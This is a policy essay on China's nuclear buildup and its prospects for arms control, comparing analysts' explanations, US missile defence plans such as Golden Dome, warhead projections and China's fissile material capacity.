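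The Shenzhen summit of November 2026 was a small test of this kind. Beforehand, William Alberque, a former head of NATO's nuclear non-proliferation centre, saw "no real chance of China entering into arms control" (Cook, 2026, *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump*). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin set no timetable for their promised dialogue on nuclear risks and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). William Yang of the International Crisis Group thought China probably came away confident. He pointed out that Trump and Putin had thanked Xi for hosting, while China had avoided committing itself to a three-way negotiation it considers unfair (Cole, 2026, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*). Xi gained standing and accepted no limit, as Zhao would have predicted. But Wu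 does not expect China to accept limits yet either, so the result favours Zhao only slightly.

China can also gain from the talks themselves. Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, argues that Beijing wins concessions from Washington by promising dialogue and threatening to withdraw from it. In 2024, Zhao raised the similar possibility that China could demand an easing of American pressure on its political or economic system before joining arms control talks. A growing arsenal should make this tactic more effective, because Washington will concede more to discuss 1,000 warheads than 300. China would then have good reason to begin talks but much less reason to conclude them.

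### Who in China could argue for restraint

Under Deng Xiaoping in the 1980s, China put economic development ahead of military spending and chose not to deploy some new weapons, such as the neutron bomb. Nuclear scientists had direct access to China's leaders in the early decades of the programme, and many later met Western colleagues and came to favour arms control. Leveringhaus, in *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements* (2025), credits these experts with helping to get China to sign the test-ban treaty in 1996.

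That community has shrunk since 2012. Some of its senior members are retiring, the pandemic interrupted foreign travel, and the Communist Party has tightened its control of universities. Zhao reports that Chinese experts held a modest debate around 2016 about whether to expand the arsenal, but Xi's preference for a stronger force made it irrelevant. Some senior civilians later doubted that building so many silos was wise, but then stopped speaking about it. Many other experts did not know about the silos until foreign researchers found them.

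The party has raised the public standing of nuclear weapons. Leveringhaus describes how it celebrates "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that produced China's first atomic test in 1964, its hydrogen bomb test in 1967 and its first satellite in 1970. The party invokes the programme's spirit to motivate scientists and ordinary citizens. An official who proposes fewer warheads therefore risks seeming to belittle a national achievement. The Rocket Force, the navy and the air force all have nuclear missions now, so each has an interest in a larger programme. Xi tends to give general instructions on defence, and Zhao thinks officials are likely to do more than they believe Xi wants, because doing less would be dangerous for them.

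The purges have added to that danger. In 2023 the party removed Li Yuchao, the commander of the Rocket Force, along with two of his deputies and a former commander, Zhou Yaning. The party cited corruption, which according to Leveringhaus can mean anything from buying faulty equipment to leaking information or being disloyal. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that fear of appearing disloyal has made generals less and less willing to support anything politically risky, including arms control negotiations.

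These pressures make it unlikely that the armed forces or the experts will propose limits. But if Xi wanted a treaty, the same concentration of power would leave almost nobody able to block it. Zhao's essay names no officer who suffered for favouring restraint, and Leveringhaus warns against assuming that the domestic changes make Beijing uninterested in arms control. Leveringhaus's account of the experts' decline relies partly on Zhao's 2024 report, so the two sources are not fully independent.

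### Whether a treaty could provide recognition

All the evidence about motive is indirect. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) refers to "ongoing uncertainty" about why China is expanding its forces, which a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July 2026 highlighted. China said in its November 2025 white paper that it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security", as Liang (2026) reported in *Arms Control Today*. Zhao acknowledges that senior officials have never explained how more warheads would improve relations with Washington.

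Some of Zhao's earlier evidence also supports a more ordinary motive, the wish to avoid war. In *Managing the Sino-American Dispute Over Missile Defense*, Zhao (2020) described an unusually open debate in China in which supporters of expansion called a larger arsenal the key to preventing a war with the United States. Most countries want the same from nuclear weapons, and that goal does not require Washington to change its view of China's political system.

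American strategists doubt that the political plan can work. Soviet nuclear weapons helped deter a direct war with the United States, but they did not stop economic sanctions, proxy wars or political pressure. Zhao replies that Chinese leaders do not draw a clear line between military and political conflict. They could, for example, raise military tension around Taiwan until Washington reduced its officials' visits there. This makes their belief in the plan easier to understand, but it does not show how warheads would end export controls. If the controls stay in place as the arsenal grows, Chinese leaders might lose faith in the plan or decide that they still have too few warheads.

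If Zhao is right that Xi mainly wants recognition, however, a treaty that gave China equal rank might be attractive. Zhao writes that Beijing expects the United States to keep larger and more sophisticated nuclear forces despite China's buildup. A common ceiling on stockpiled warheads would therefore give China a formal equality that it does not expect to achieve by building.

One reply, suggested by Zhao's 2024 report, is that Chinese leaders want the United States to accept their political system and respect their interests, and an equal number of warheads would guarantee neither. They would also fear that Washington could spend the money it saved under a treaty limiting nuclear weapons on weapons the treaty did not cover. Zhao also finds that almost all Chinese experts share the distrust of arms control that Wu and Wheeler described. After Shenzhen, Xi knows that China can gain recognition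 at a summit without giving up any weapons.

This is a good reply to the idea of a treaty that deals only with numbers. It is less convincing if the treaty comes with a wider political settlement, since that is close to what Chinese officials say they want. In *The Economist*, Zhao (2025) argued that leading on nuclear rules would serve China's interests better than fuelling an arms race, but Zhao thinks Beijing is not yet inclined to take this advice.

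### What could still change Beijing's course

Zhao's proposals start with the political relationship. The 2024 report recommends that the US and Chinese governments discuss principles of behaviour, as Washington and Moscow did in 1972 when they signed a short agreement on the basis of their relations. Zhao concedes that the 1972 agreement was more symbolic than substantive. In the Helsinki talks later in the 1970s, the Soviet bloc gained recognition of sovereign rights and the West gained promises on human rights. A similar exchange today would address what Chinese leaders say they want first, but both sides would have to define their demands much more clearly.

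Pressure from many countries at once might also have some effect. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, China has been more open to arms control proposals that include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council than to American demands alone. But all five are now strengthening their nuclear forces, and other countries are becoming more receptive to China's argument that the United States is the greater threat. China's preference for large forums also does not necessarily show interest in arms control, because, as Zhao pointed out in 2024, it can rely on other countries there to block agreements it dislikes.

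In September 2026 Zhao put the most weight on whether each government will align its policies with its stated aim of preventing nuclear war. The most specific proposal, in the Foreign Affairs essay, starts from that aim. Because each side fears that the other will use nuclear weapons first, Zhao suggests that they discuss what changes in their forces and deployments would make a promise of no first use believable. If those talks went well, Washington could limit the nuclear weapons it deploys in the Asia-Pacific in return for limits on China's shorter-range systems.

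That would limit capability while demanding much less of China than a ceiling on the whole arsenal. If it covered the DF-26, it would affect about 100 warheads but would not affect the silo fields. China would still have to disclose how many of its DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role, which it has never done.

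## The view that American forces, more than Chinese numbers, will decide

Wu and Zhao focus mainly on China, Wu on what Chinese strategists believe about survivability and Zhao on what Xi wants from Washington. Other analysts think the answer depends more on what the United States builds. Some of them want Washington to limit its missile defences and counterforce weapons so that China can safely stop its buildup, while others want Washington to build more so that China has a reason to bargain.

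### A force built against the main adversary

Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher who has spent years estimating China's stocks of weapons material, makes the fullest recent case for restraint. Drawing on Chinese-language sources, Zhang argues that China's leaders have always sized their nuclear force against whichever country they saw as the main threat. In 1965, when they saw both superpowers that way, they approved four types of missile, with targets ranging from American bases in Asia to Moscow and the continental United States. After the border clashes of 1969, they concentrated on the Soviet Union. They were in such a hurry that they put the warhead for the DF-3, a missile that could reach Soviet cities, into production before its proof test.

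By the 1980s China could strike back at Soviet cities. Its leaders judged this sufficient and stopped building weapons and producing fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that warheads need, even though China had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States, then almost an ally. American research supports part of this account. NSRI's *China Historical Plutonium Production*, which Christopher Yeaw co-wrote before he became an assistant secretary of state, reports that China apparently halted plutonium production for weapons in the late 1980s or early 1990s.

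Zhang thinks that Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011. Because of American counterforce weapons and missile defences, China's existing force no longer met the old standard of being able to strike back reliably. Chinese leaders decided how large the new force would be during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

This account helps explain why American missile defence plans in 1983 and 2002 did not produce a comparable buildup, a question Zhao raised. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) wrote that China's leaders delayed because they had other uses for the money and saw no immediate foreign threat. In Zhang's account, too, the same American weapons would have mattered much less while Washington was not the likely enemy. But this explanation also partly supports Zhao's view. If a change of adversary started the buildup, politics decided whether China would build,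 and American weapons mainly affected how much, so Washington could cancel every interceptor and still be the main adversary.

China's halt in the 1980s is better evidence that it can stop building than that it will accept limits. China stopped without a treaty, and it had other reasons to stop. Deng wanted the money for economic development, and relations with Moscow were improving. A 1972 treaty limited Soviet missile defences as well, so Chinese planners did not have to prepare for growing defences around Soviet cities.

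Still, a government that has already stopped for its own reasons gives up little by signing a limit at that level. The 1996 test-ban treaty partly fits this pattern. According to Zhang, the present buildup draws on warhead designs that China completed before it stopped testing, so China signed once it had designs it could use. Wu's view that the treaty was a loss for China could also be right, if China settled for designs that were good enough.

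### Golden Dome

Of all American programmes, advocates of restraint worry most about Golden Dome, a planned missile defence with several layers, including interceptors in space. President Trump ordered it in January 2025. Earlier administrations said their homeland defences were meant for small attacks by countries such as North Korea. Trump's order also covers attacks by "peer" adversaries, meaning Russia and China.

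The Pentagon has since set a narrower first goal. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, announced in September 2026 that it would come in two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due by 2028, will link existing systems to protect against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by rogue states. The second, due by 2035, will add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for the space interceptors, and flight tests are to begin in 2027. An interceptor in orbit could in principle hit a missile while it is climbing, before it releases its warheads and decoys.

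How much of this the United States will build is unclear. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully carried out Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein says his programme will cost $185 billion over ten years, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it. Trump asked Congress for another $18 billion for 2027, but the Senate majority leader, John Thune, now considers the request unlikely to pass.

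China cannot easily wait for the outcome, because missiles and silos also take years to build. Its planners are preparing for the defences of 2035 more than for those of today. In *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, Ellis (2025), who does not advocate restraint, describes the present national system as ineffective against China.

American assurances have had little effect either. Jiang (2026), in *What is nuclear order?*, complains that Washington placed the THAAD missile defence system in South Korea and described it as protection against North Korea, but declined to offer China public commitments or technical safeguards to that effect. Jiang also recalls Trump's statement that the United States reserved the right to intercept missiles aimed at its territory from anywhere and at any time.

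### How many warheads would be enough

A simple calculation shows why these defences matter for arms control. Suppose China wants *R* warheads to arrive after it has suffered a first strike. The strike destroys a share *k* of its force, and missile defences stop a share *d* of what China then launches. The force it needs is

*N* = *R* / ((1 − *k*)(1 − *d*))

If China wants 20 warheads to reach their targets, and expects a first strike to destroy 90 per cent of its arsenal and defences to stop half of the rest, it needs 400 warheads. Forty would survive the strike and 20 would get through the defences. If the defences stopped three quarters instead, it would need 800. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values and no government has published its assumptions.

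| Warheads needed for 20 to arrive | No defence | Defences stop 50% | Defences stop 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strike destroys 80% | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| First strike destroys 90% | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| First strike destroys 95% | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |

Better counterforce has the same effect as better defence. Raising the share of China's force destroyed in a first strike from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the force China needs to retaliate, and so does raising the share of surviving weapons intercepted from 50 to 75 per cent.

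A limit on missiles alone would therefore not reassure Beijing. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 481 warheads for its intercontinental and submarine missiles. With *k* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.5, about 24 would arrive. Suppose a treaty held China at 481 but let the United States improve its defences until they stopped three quarters of incoming warheads. Only about 12 would then arrive, and China could not build more to compensate. A Chinese negotiator who accepted a fixed number would also want some limit on *k* and *d*, or at least a right to reopen the agreement if they rose.

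The calculation treats *k* and *d* as fixed shares, although both would usually fall as China's force grew. An attacker would have to find and hit more targets, and the defences would have to intercept more warheads. To stop three quarters of the survivors from a force of 800, American defences would have to hit 60 warheads, three times as many as the 20 they hit in the first example. If they could hit only 20 however many arrived, China would need 400 warheads for 20 to get through and 600 for 40. The formula therefore probably overstates how many extra warheads China would need to offset a better defence.

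It also leaves out what China can do besides building more warheads. Decoys and manoeuvring missiles lower *d*, and launch on warning lowers *k*. If launch on warning cut the share destroyed from 90 to 80 per cent, China would need only half as many warheads, but it would have to accept a higher risk of launching on a false alarm. A treaty that capped China's warheads without limiting American defences might push it towards launch on warning. China might need more warheads, however, if a surprise attack cut the roads or killed the commanders, because that could keep it from using many of the surviving warheads it has in storage.

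The number that matters most, *R*, is a political judgement. Mao told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. If *k* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.5, a force of 80 warheads is needed for four to arrive, and 1,000 for 50 to arrive. The calculation leaves out weapons for a regional war and warheads that leaders want because they expect to gain respect from them. If Zhao is right about Xi, there may be no fixed *R*.

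### What restraint would involve

Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the minimum*, agrees with much of Zhang's diagnosis. Goldstein argues that China moved away from its old minimal force because accurate American weapons and missile defences weakened its confidence that it could retaliate. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, oppose the missile defence plan.

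The day before the Shenzhen summit, Zhang (2026) proposed in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* that the three presidents agree on principles for negotiation and leave warhead numbers to their experts. The presidents agreed only to a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls for all five recognised nuclear powers to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. The freeze would stop an American buildup, but China has always refused one, and it would not by itself limit interceptors.

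An older proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2020) addresses the problem more directly. Carnegie called missile defence the strongest external driver of China's nuclear modernisation and suggested that the two countries jointly study whether the American system could be limited to stopping North Korean missiles. The first stage of Golden Dome might stay within that limit, but the second almost certainly would not if it does what Trump ordered.

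Restraint on defences would still leave *k*. Jiang notes that Washington has consistently refused to promise not to target China's means of retaliation. American officials have been moving further from such a promise. According to Perry World House, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, wants limited nuclear options that the United States could use to manage escalation in a conventional war. Such options make it harder to persuade Chinese planners that Washington accepts mutual vulnerability, even if they don't threaten China's whole arsenal.

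### Building up in order to bargain

Yeaw, now responsible for arms control at the State Department, expects China to become less willing to negotiate as it grows stronger. In the Hudson Institute's *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026), a transcript of a talk in Washington that February, he asks rhetorically whether China will have any incentive to accept meaningful arms control once it has reached "parity or better". On this view, Washington has to change China's incentives before China catches up.

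Yeaw also thinks the old treaties covered too little. He sorts warheads into six categories, intercontinental and regional for each of the United States, Russia and China. New START covered two of the six when it expired. China's two categories had no limits and were growing quickly. Yeaw points out that the United States could put more warheads on its ICBMs, convert bombers back to nuclear use and reopen missile tubes on its submarines now that the treaty has expired. He left those decisions to the Pentagon. In *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, Secretary of State Rubio promised to negotiate only "from a position of strength" and warned Russia and China not to expect the United States to stand still.

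CSBA, a Washington research centre, comes closer than either official to arguing that the United States should build up its forces to make China bargain. It proposes a "dual-track strategy" that combines measured steps to gain leverage with matching arms control proposals. The reasoning is that China has so far lost very little by refusing, since New START limited American deployments while China built freely. If the United States took a warhead out of storage for each new Chinese one, China would pay for a larger arsenal without improving its relative position, and might prefer to limit both. The United States is well placed for this kind of race in the short run because it has about 1,930 stockpiled warheads that it does not deploy.

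For the plan to work, China must prefer limits to an arms race and believe that the United States would stop its buildup if China accepted them. The second condition is hard to meet. Rebeccah Heinrichs, Yeaw's host at the Hudson Institute, sat on the congressional commission that reviewed American nuclear strategy in 2023. She recalled its unanimous finding that the current modernisation programme was "necessary but not sufficient" for facing two nuclear peers. If the United States needs the extra weapons to deter Russia and China at once, it cannot easily give them up in return for China accepting limits.

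Some who favour a stronger American force do not believe in the bargain. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research centre, Trachtenberg (2025) thinks China's arsenal supports its wish to expand its power at America's expense. If so, China would be unlikely to trade the arsenal for stability. This view is close to Zhao's forecast and implies that an American buildup might deter China but would not bring a treaty.

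### NATO's decision of 1979

The main precedent for building weapons while negotiating limits on them comes from Europe. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with several warheads that threatened western Europe, where NATO had no comparable land-based missiles. On 12 December 1979, NATO (1979) announced that it would deploy 572 American missiles (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles) and backed an American offer to negotiate limits. The ministers argued that committing to deploy would provide a foundation for "serious negotiations".

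They wanted the talks to begin with land-based missiles of this class, with equal ceilings and equal rights for both sides, and each side had to be able to verify the other's compliance. NATO also promised to reconsider how many missiles it needed in light of the results.

The talks opened in November 1981 and made no progress. In 1983 the West German parliament approved the deployment and the Soviet Union walked out. iiab.live's *NATO Double-Track Decision* dates the end of the dispute to December 1987, when the two superpowers agreed to destroy their missiles of this kind by signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

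The deployment gave Washington something to trade, and Moscow probably would not have destroyed its SS-20s if NATO had no missiles to destroy in return. But Moscow first walked out of the talks, and the treaty came eight years after the decision, once Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power and changed Soviet policy. The precedent therefore shows that new weapons can be useful once a rival wants an agreement, but it is much weaker evidence that they make the rival want one.

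NATO also made its offer on the first day. By contrast, when a reporter asked Yeaw what argument might persuade Beijing that a treaty was in its interest, he replied that he did not know exactly what path Washington would take. The NATO ministers also observed that the Soviet Union of 1979 had already achieved parity with the United States in intercontinental forces, yet it was negotiating. This casts some doubt on Yeaw's belief that parity would end China's interest in arms control.

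An offer on regional missiles would follow the 1979 precedent more closely. Jiang lists American intermediate-range missiles based with Asian allies among China's worries, and Washington could offer to limit them in return for limits on China's DF-26. Zhao suggested a similar exchange for nuclear weapons in the region.

The second stage of Golden Dome may be a better bargaining chip than more warheads. China fears it, the United States has not built it, and Congress may not pay for it. Washington could offer to give up interceptors in space in return for a limit on the number of Chinese warheads that can reach the United States. This would satisfy both Zhang's concern about defences and CSBA's wish for leverage. But Trump would have to be willing to trade the project away.

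### How each camp answers the other

Advocates of restraint reply that pressure makes China build more. In 2020, Zhao described an open Chinese debate about a larger arsenal, which took place while Washington was threatening to spend Beijing "into oblivion". Kimball's *Why We Must Reject Calls for a U.S. Nuclear Buildup* (2023) argues, in response to the congressional commission, that an unconstrained race has only losers. The Arms Control Association's *Rebuttals to Common Arguments for Deploying More U.S. Strategic Warheads* adds that American calls for expansion have become an obstacle to a new treaty with Russia. That obstacle matters for China too, because Beijing makes deep American and Russian cuts a condition for joining arms control.

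They can also ask which side would find the race more expensive. If Golden Dome raised *d* from 0 to 0.75, the force China needed in the example would grow from 200 to 800 warheads. For each of those 600 additional warheads, the United States would have spent $2 billion on the budget office's figure for the full system, or about $300 million on Guetlein's. This is a rough guide, because the system would also protect against other countries and nobody has shown that it would stop three quarters of incoming warheads. But China does not look likely to run out of money first in a missile defence race. Bringing American warheads out of storage would cost much less than missile defence.

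The other camp answers that the United States has already tried restraint. Schneider (2026) pointed out in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that, as of July 2026, Washington had still not acted to deploy more nuclear weapons. China's arsenal more than doubled during these years. Ellis adds that China kept a small force when the United States and Russia had far more weapons than today, so self-defence cannot explain why it wants a large one now. Ellis infers that Beijing intends to coerce its neighbours, above all Taiwan, while deterring the United States from helping them. If so, American acceptance of mutual vulnerability would give China the protection it needs for coercion.

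Ellis's comparison of arsenals shows less than it seems to, because China's ability to retaliate depends on how accurately the United States can strike and how much it can intercept, and both can improve while the number of American warheads falls. New START limited deployed warheads but put almost no limits on missile defence, so it was not the restraint Zhang has in mind. The concern about Taiwan is more serious, because a Chinese force that is certain to survive deters an American attack on China and also makes an American president more cautious about defending Taiwan. Zhang's argument may explain why China built the force, but it doesn't show how a later Chinese leader will use it.

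Advocates of pressure can make a similar complaint about the evidence against them. The United States threatened an arms race in 2020 but did not begin one, and Beijing may have learned from the threats only that Washington was hostile. More recent threats have worked no better. Trump spoke of resuming nuclear tests after New START expired, but Zhao told reporters that Beijing had little incentive to respond because American actions against Venezuela, Iran and Greenland had reduced the international pressure on China (The Star, *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement*, 2026).

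### What would tell the two apart

An actual offer would be the best test. If Washington proposed to forgo space interceptors in return for a ceiling on Chinese intercontinental warheads, and Beijing refused even to discuss a number, the restraint camp's case would be much weaker. If instead the United States began deploying stored warheads with a clear offer to reverse the step, and China entered talks to limit both arsenals, the pressure camp would have the evidence it now lacks. If China responded by building more silos, that would count against pressure. If China simply stopped building, as it did in the 1980s, that would support Zhang's account of the buildup but would not show that China will sign an agreement.

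Congress may refuse to fund the second stage of Golden Dome, which would provide a weaker test of this view. Zhang would expect China to build less, but China might not trust the refusal to last, and outsiders might not notice a change for years. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that Chinese warhead production had slowed, but Schneider thinks a slowdown makes no sense when China is adding missiles.

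It may be easier to watch which weapons China builds. A force meant to overcome Golden Dome would need more intercontinental missiles, better decoys and gliders that manoeuvre in flight. It would have little use for low-yield warheads on regional missiles, because Golden Dome protects the American homeland. The Pentagon thinks China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons. If China kept adding those after the United States limited its homeland defences, Ellis's explanation would look stronger. Even then, Beijing could point to Colby's limited nuclear options as a reason for having its own. Zhao thinks widening gaps in perception now shape the nuclear relationship more than deliberate strategy does. Each government could easily mistake the other's response to its own weapons for proof of aggressive intent.

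## How close to parity China can get

The forecasts assume Chinese arsenals of very different sizes. Wu's argument requires only a force that Chinese planners trust to survive an attack, which could mean several hundred warheads. Wheeler thought China might insist on numerical equality, and Yeaw doubts China will want limits once it has equality. It therefore matters whether and how soon China could reach parity, and whether its leaders are trying to.

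### The Pentagon's projections and their record

Most public forecasts start from the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on Chinese military power. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads and expected it to at least double within ten years. The Pentagon then raised its projections twice, as Kristensen and colleagues recount. In November 2021 it wrote that China could have 700 warheads by 2027 and as many as 1,000 by 2030. The following year it estimated that China had more than 400 and projected about 1,500 by 2035.

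The Pentagon has since kept its figure for 2030 but dropped the one for 2035, which was 1,500. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the 2025 edition is shorter because it concentrates on new information, so a missing item need not mean that the Pentagon has changed its mind. But the longer 2023 and 2024 editions left out the 2035 figure too. That figure was probably never an independent finding. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon extended the growth of 2019 to 2023 to get its 2030 figure, and the same trend reaches 1,500 in 2035.

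The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), published on 23 December 2025, reported that China's stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 because production had slowed, but that China was still on track to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) contrasted the slowdown with an estimated 100 additional warheads a year since 2020. The last two editions both came out in the second half of December, and the Pentagon had not published a new one by early December 2026, so its newest count describes the arsenal of two years ago.

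Schneider rejects the slowdown because China appears to have armed many more silos. In early 2025 the Federation of American Scientists thought about 30 were armed, and by December the Pentagon thought more than 100 were. That difference alone implies more than 70 additional warheads in the field. China has also been upgrading the factories that make warhead components. Schneider suspects that Chinese disinformation, bad analysis or both produced the Pentagon's warhead estimate, but his only evidence of deception is that the result is implausible. But China can arm a missile with a warhead built in an earlier year, and Kristensen and colleagues think it has already made many warheads for missiles it is still fielding. Upgrading the factories might even reduce their output for a time.

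American projections of China's arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had between 150 and 360 warheads and could have more than 800 by 1994. China was about to stop producing plutonium for weapons, and it still has fewer than 800 warheads today. In 1999 the agency projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon counted that year. The Pentagon's own 2020 forecast was much too low. It expected the arsenal to double within ten years, but the doubling took about two, perhaps because, as Zhang believes, Chinese leaders had decided on a larger force in 2015 and 2016.

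General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". China did outpace the 2020 forecast, but not those from 1984 and 1999.

### Warheads per year

Going from 620 warheads in January 2026 to 1,000 in January 2030 would take 95 new warheads a year. (If the Pentagon means the end of 2030, 76 a year would be enough.) In the latest year with estimates, the total rose by only about 20, from roughly 600 to 620. The average increase since 2019 is about 47 a year. The table projects all three rates forward.

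| Warheads added each year | Stockpile in January 2030 | Stockpile in January 2035 | Year it would reach 3,700, the present US stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (latest year) | 700 | 800 | 2180 |
| 47 (average since 2019) | about 810 | about 1,040 | 2091 |
| 95 (needed for 1,000 by 2030) | 1,000 | 1,475 | 2058 |

The lowest rate is the least reliable. Analysts round both totals and base them partly on the Pentagon's count, so an estimated rise of 20 could easily be 50 or zero. A single slow year is also weak evidence about the next four, particularly if China is rebuilding its factories. But the Pentagon's projection for 2030 now depends on production speeding up again and staying fast for several years.

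Even at the highest rate, China would not match the American warhead stockpile before the 2050s. In Defense One's *How big will China's nuclear arsenal get?*, the American security analyst Jacob Stokes similarly calculates that China would match it in 2056 by adding 100 warheads a year. Stokes points out that China could speed up, since the United States built thousands of warheads a year at its Cold War peak. To reach 3,700 warheads by January 2035, China would need to add about 340 a year, more than three times its fastest recent pace.

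Some forecasts assume much more than that. Schneider cites Richard Fisher, an American analyst of China's military, who thinks China could have between 6,328 and 8,260 warheads by 2035. Even the lower number would require China to add more than 600 warheads a year from now on. *China 2035*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research centre, sets out three scenarios for the arsenal. It assumes that China currently produces 100 warheads a year, a rate that the Pentagon's latest finding puts in doubt.

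All these dates are based on the American stockpile staying at 3,700 warheads. China could also reach parity if the United States and Russia cut their arsenals, as Wheeler expected. Under a common ceiling of 1,000 stockpiled warheads, China could match them by about 2030 at the Pentagon's projected rate, decades sooner than through its own buildup alone.

### Parity in what

Other measures give much earlier dates.

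| Measure | China | United States | When China could match the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 475 | 450 (50 of them empty) | Already ahead |
| ICBM launchers with missiles | just over 300 | 400 | About 2030 |
| China's whole stockpile against US deployed warheads | 620 | 1,770 | About 2038, at 95 a year |
| Deployed warheads | about 34 | 1,770 | About 2038, at 95 a year and with every warhead deployed |
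| Stockpiled warheads | 620 | 3,700 | 2058, at 95 a year |

Kristensen and colleagues think just over 300 of China's 475 ICBM launchers may have missiles assigned to them. China would pass Russia's 324 by loading about 20 more silos, and reach the United States' 400 by loading about 95 more, or 24 a year until 2030. That looks easily achievable if the Pentagon is right that China has already loaded over 100 silos. The Pentagon estimates that China has 400 ICBMs and 550 launchers, which would mean China already has as many ICBMs as the United States. Korda cautions that the launcher figure may include silos still under construction.

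China could therefore have as many ICBMs as either the United States or Russia by about 2030 and still have far fewer warheads in its stockpile. Both countries have many more warheads on submarines and for bombers than China does.

American officials have sometimes argued that totals matter less than readiness. In 2021 Lieutenant General Thomas Bussiere, then deputy head of Strategic Command, told reporters who asked about the gap that the command looked at what each country had "operationally fielded". By that standard China is further behind than it is in total warheads, since it keeps nearly all of them in storage. But *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi 2026) reports SIPRI's view that China may be deploying more of its weapons. China could deploy several hundred more warheads without building any, by moving them from depots to missiles. Kristensen and colleagues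 doubt that Xi would hand many to the armed forces in normal times while he is still purging their commanders.

Whether Yeaw's warning is plausible also depends on the measure. In February 2026 he told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that China might achieve parity "within the next four or five years". If he meant stockpiled warheads, China would have to build between 620 and 770 a year. If he meant China's whole stockpile against only the warheads the United States deploys, China would still need 230 or more a year, over twice its fastest recent pace. His timeline is plausible for loaded ICBMs. But having as many missiles as the United States would not end the inferiority that Wheeler thought China might want to escape before accepting a treaty.

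### Silos, plutonium and uranium

Loading the silos it already has would be China's quickest way to field more warheads. If the three northern fields now account for 150 warheads, the rest of the arsenal has 470. One warhead in each of the 320 silos would bring the total to 790, and three in each would bring it to 1,430, so the Pentagon's old figure of 1,500 for 2035 was not unreasonable. Reaching 3,700 would require about ten warheads on each silo missile. Schneider suggests that the new silo missile might be able to carry five to eight. Even with eight on each, the total would be about 3,030, and the missiles there now probably carry only one each.

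Those additional warheads would need nuclear material. Modern warheads generally use plutonium in the first stage of the explosion and highly enriched uranium in the second. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes of separated plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues judge that these stocks could support about 1,000 warheads by 2030, but that a much larger arsenal by 2035 would require China to produce more material.

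If 2.9 tonnes of plutonium is enough for 1,000 warheads, each uses about 2.9 kilograms. The same stock divided among 3,700 warheads, the American total, would provide less than 0.8 kilograms each. China would need roughly another 7.8 tonnes to go from 1,000 warheads to 3,700 without changing its designs.

The most likely source of the plutonium is a pair of CFR-600 reactors at Xiapu, on the south-east coast. They are fast breeders, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. By some estimates, together they could produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 110 warheads at about 3 kilograms each. That would sustain the Pentagon's projected pace, but producing 7.8 tonnes would take about 24 years.

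China expected the first breeder reactor to start in 2023, but in 2025 the Pentagon believed it was probably still in testing and the second was still under construction. Korda thinks recent satellite images suggest the first may now be operating. Other countries have had serious trouble running breeders. China insists both reactors are for civilian use, but according to the Center for Global Security Research, Chinese officials have also called them a "national defense investment project".

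China then has to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. It has completed one civilian plant for this at Jinta, in Gansu province, and is building two more there, expecting to finish one before 2030 and the other in the early 2030s. It has not reported its civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how much, if any, it diverts to weapons.

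China may be closer to producing more uranium. It reportedly began operating two large enrichment plants in 2023. *U.S. Enters Unprecedented Three-Way Nuclear Rivalry With China and Russia*, a Wall Street Journal report (Chin and Mandhana, 2026), describes another plant nearing completion in Sichuan province. Some American researchers believe China will probably use it to make weapons material for the first time in about four decades.

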